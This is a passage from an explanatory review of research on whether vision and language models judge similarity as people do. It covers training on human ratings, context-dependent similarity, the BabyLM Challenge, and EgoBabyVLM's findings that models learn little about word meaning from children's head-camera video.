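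| Comparison | Before training | After training | One person with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Boundary | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The largest improvement was on broad comparisons. One of the original models placed lizards near some plants and fruits because the images had similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, it placed them near other animals. The trained models could score higher than one person by learning the typical answer. They also needed fewer examples to learn new categories, and did better than the original models in 32 of 40 tests with a single example per category.

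Two of Google's Gemini models, which learn from text and images together, did about as well as the better vision models had before this training, or slightly better, but remained well behind the trained models. Adding language to vision evidently isn't enough by itself to make a model judge similarity as people do.

Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, took context into account. People chose the images most like a reference image, and the researchers turned these choices into odd-one-out problems. In one example, the options are a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model that doesn't use context picks the dog as the odd one out, because the other two are vehicles. When the reference image is a deer, people pick the canoe.

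The researchers used a small network to turn the reference image c into a matrix A_c, which changes how much each feature counts towards the similarity of two images:

s(i, j | c) = x_iᵀ A_c x_j

In a simplified version, each image has two features, one for animals and one for vehicles. The dog is (1, 0), the canoe (0, 1) and the cart (1, 1). If both features count equally, the cart is as similar to the dog as to the canoe. If the deer doubles the animal feature's weight and halves the vehicle feature's, the cart's similarity to the dog becomes 2 and its similarity to the canoe 0.5, so the canoe is the odd one out. In the real data, accounting for context improved accuracy by up to 15 per cent. It helped even the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues had already trained on human judgments.

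Both studies trained only vision models, and Born and colleagues leave vision-language models to future work. Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest that language models may have a similar weakness, since predicting text mainly rewards distinguishing between likely words, not relating them to unlikely ones. They don't test this, and other evidence suggests the opposite. The broadest distinctions were the most prominent in the token vectors that Nava and Wyart studied, and base models match people better between categories than within them. Training a language model on human judgments would therefore probably help most if it used fine comparisons, such as whether a robin is more like a sparrow or a penguin.

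Context may also be less of a problem for base models than for these vision models, which give an image the same vector whatever surrounds it. Hu and colleagues showed that a base model already changes its vector for a word depending on the sentence, but those changes would still need to match how people's understanding of the word changes.

If a model matched people only after training on their ratings, that would show it could learn which concepts people consider similar, but not that it had learned any of this by predicting text. The model would also reproduce the views of whoever supplied the ratings. Muttenthaler and colleagues note that human judgments may vary between cultures and contain mistakes, so a perfect match may not always be desirable.

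### Learning from what a child sees and hears

Children learn from far less language than a base model, but they also see what people are talking about. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes main tracks limited to 10 million and 100 million words, and an additional track with images. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), this year's edition keeps the upper limit of 100 million words and adds a multilingual track.

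*Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) explains that the challenge's track with images provides about 50 million words of text, along with captioned pictures. Most of the captions come from web pages. *Looking to Learn* (2025) describes the challenge's tests, which include judging grammar and matching captions to pictures. Good results on these tests would be weak evidence that a model's concepts are human-like. Captioned pictures are also unlike a child's experience, because parents seldom describe what is in front of a child as neatly as a caption does.

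Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, used more realistic material. Their main source is BabyView, 863 hours of video from cameras on young children's heads, with transcripts of the speech. They compared it with roughly similar amounts of video from adults' head cameras, instructional videos and captioned pictures. To measure how well words and images go together, they compared the similarity scores of real pairs with those of shuffled pairs. Their measure is 0 if shuffling makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap.

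They trained two kinds of model on each source. One learned to match text with images, as CLIP does, and the other learned to write captions, as LLaVA does. The table shows how well these models linked words and sentences to pictures. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Training material | Match between words and images | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's head cameras | 0.01 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
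| Adults' head cameras | 0.02 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.19 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 0.92 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The models learned almost nothing about what words refer to from the material closest to a child's experience. Lin and colleagues describe a more encouraging earlier study by Vong and colleagues, in which a model trained on 61 hours of video from a single child learned to associate some words with objects, though it remains uncertain how robust such learning is.

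Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between their sources to how well words and images match. To test this, they shuffled some of the captions, and performance fell as they shuffled more. But with three quarters of the captions shuffled, the matching model still scored 61.2 per cent, well above its score with any of the videos, so a poor match is probably not the only difficulty. The videos also differ from captioned pictures in image quality and in how people speak. Utterances in the children's recordings, for example, are only about five words long.

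The same study tested whether images improve a model's knowledge of language. The test is especially relevant to base models because the captioning models started from a small GPT-2 trained only to predict the text in its source. After learning to caption images, GPT-2 did worse on tests of word meaning, including one on the visual properties of things. Its score fell from 55.8 to 53.2 per cent with the children's recordings and from 71.8 to 60.3 per cent with the captioned pictures.

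GPT-2's overall language score fell by similar amounts whether or not the captions matched the pictures, which suggests that the drop may have come from forgetting earlier training rather than from the images themselves. The matching models, which continued training on text while they learned from images, had much smaller drops in most cases. But they didn't clearly improve either, even with well-matched captions. These models are very small and had little training, so larger ones might still benefit.

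Lin and colleagues suggest several things children have that the models lack. Children can follow a speaker's gaze or pointing finger to find out what a word refers to. They can also connect speech with earlier or upcoming events and see the effects of their own actions. The models only processed recordings, so the experiments don't show what a system would learn about hammers by picking one up.
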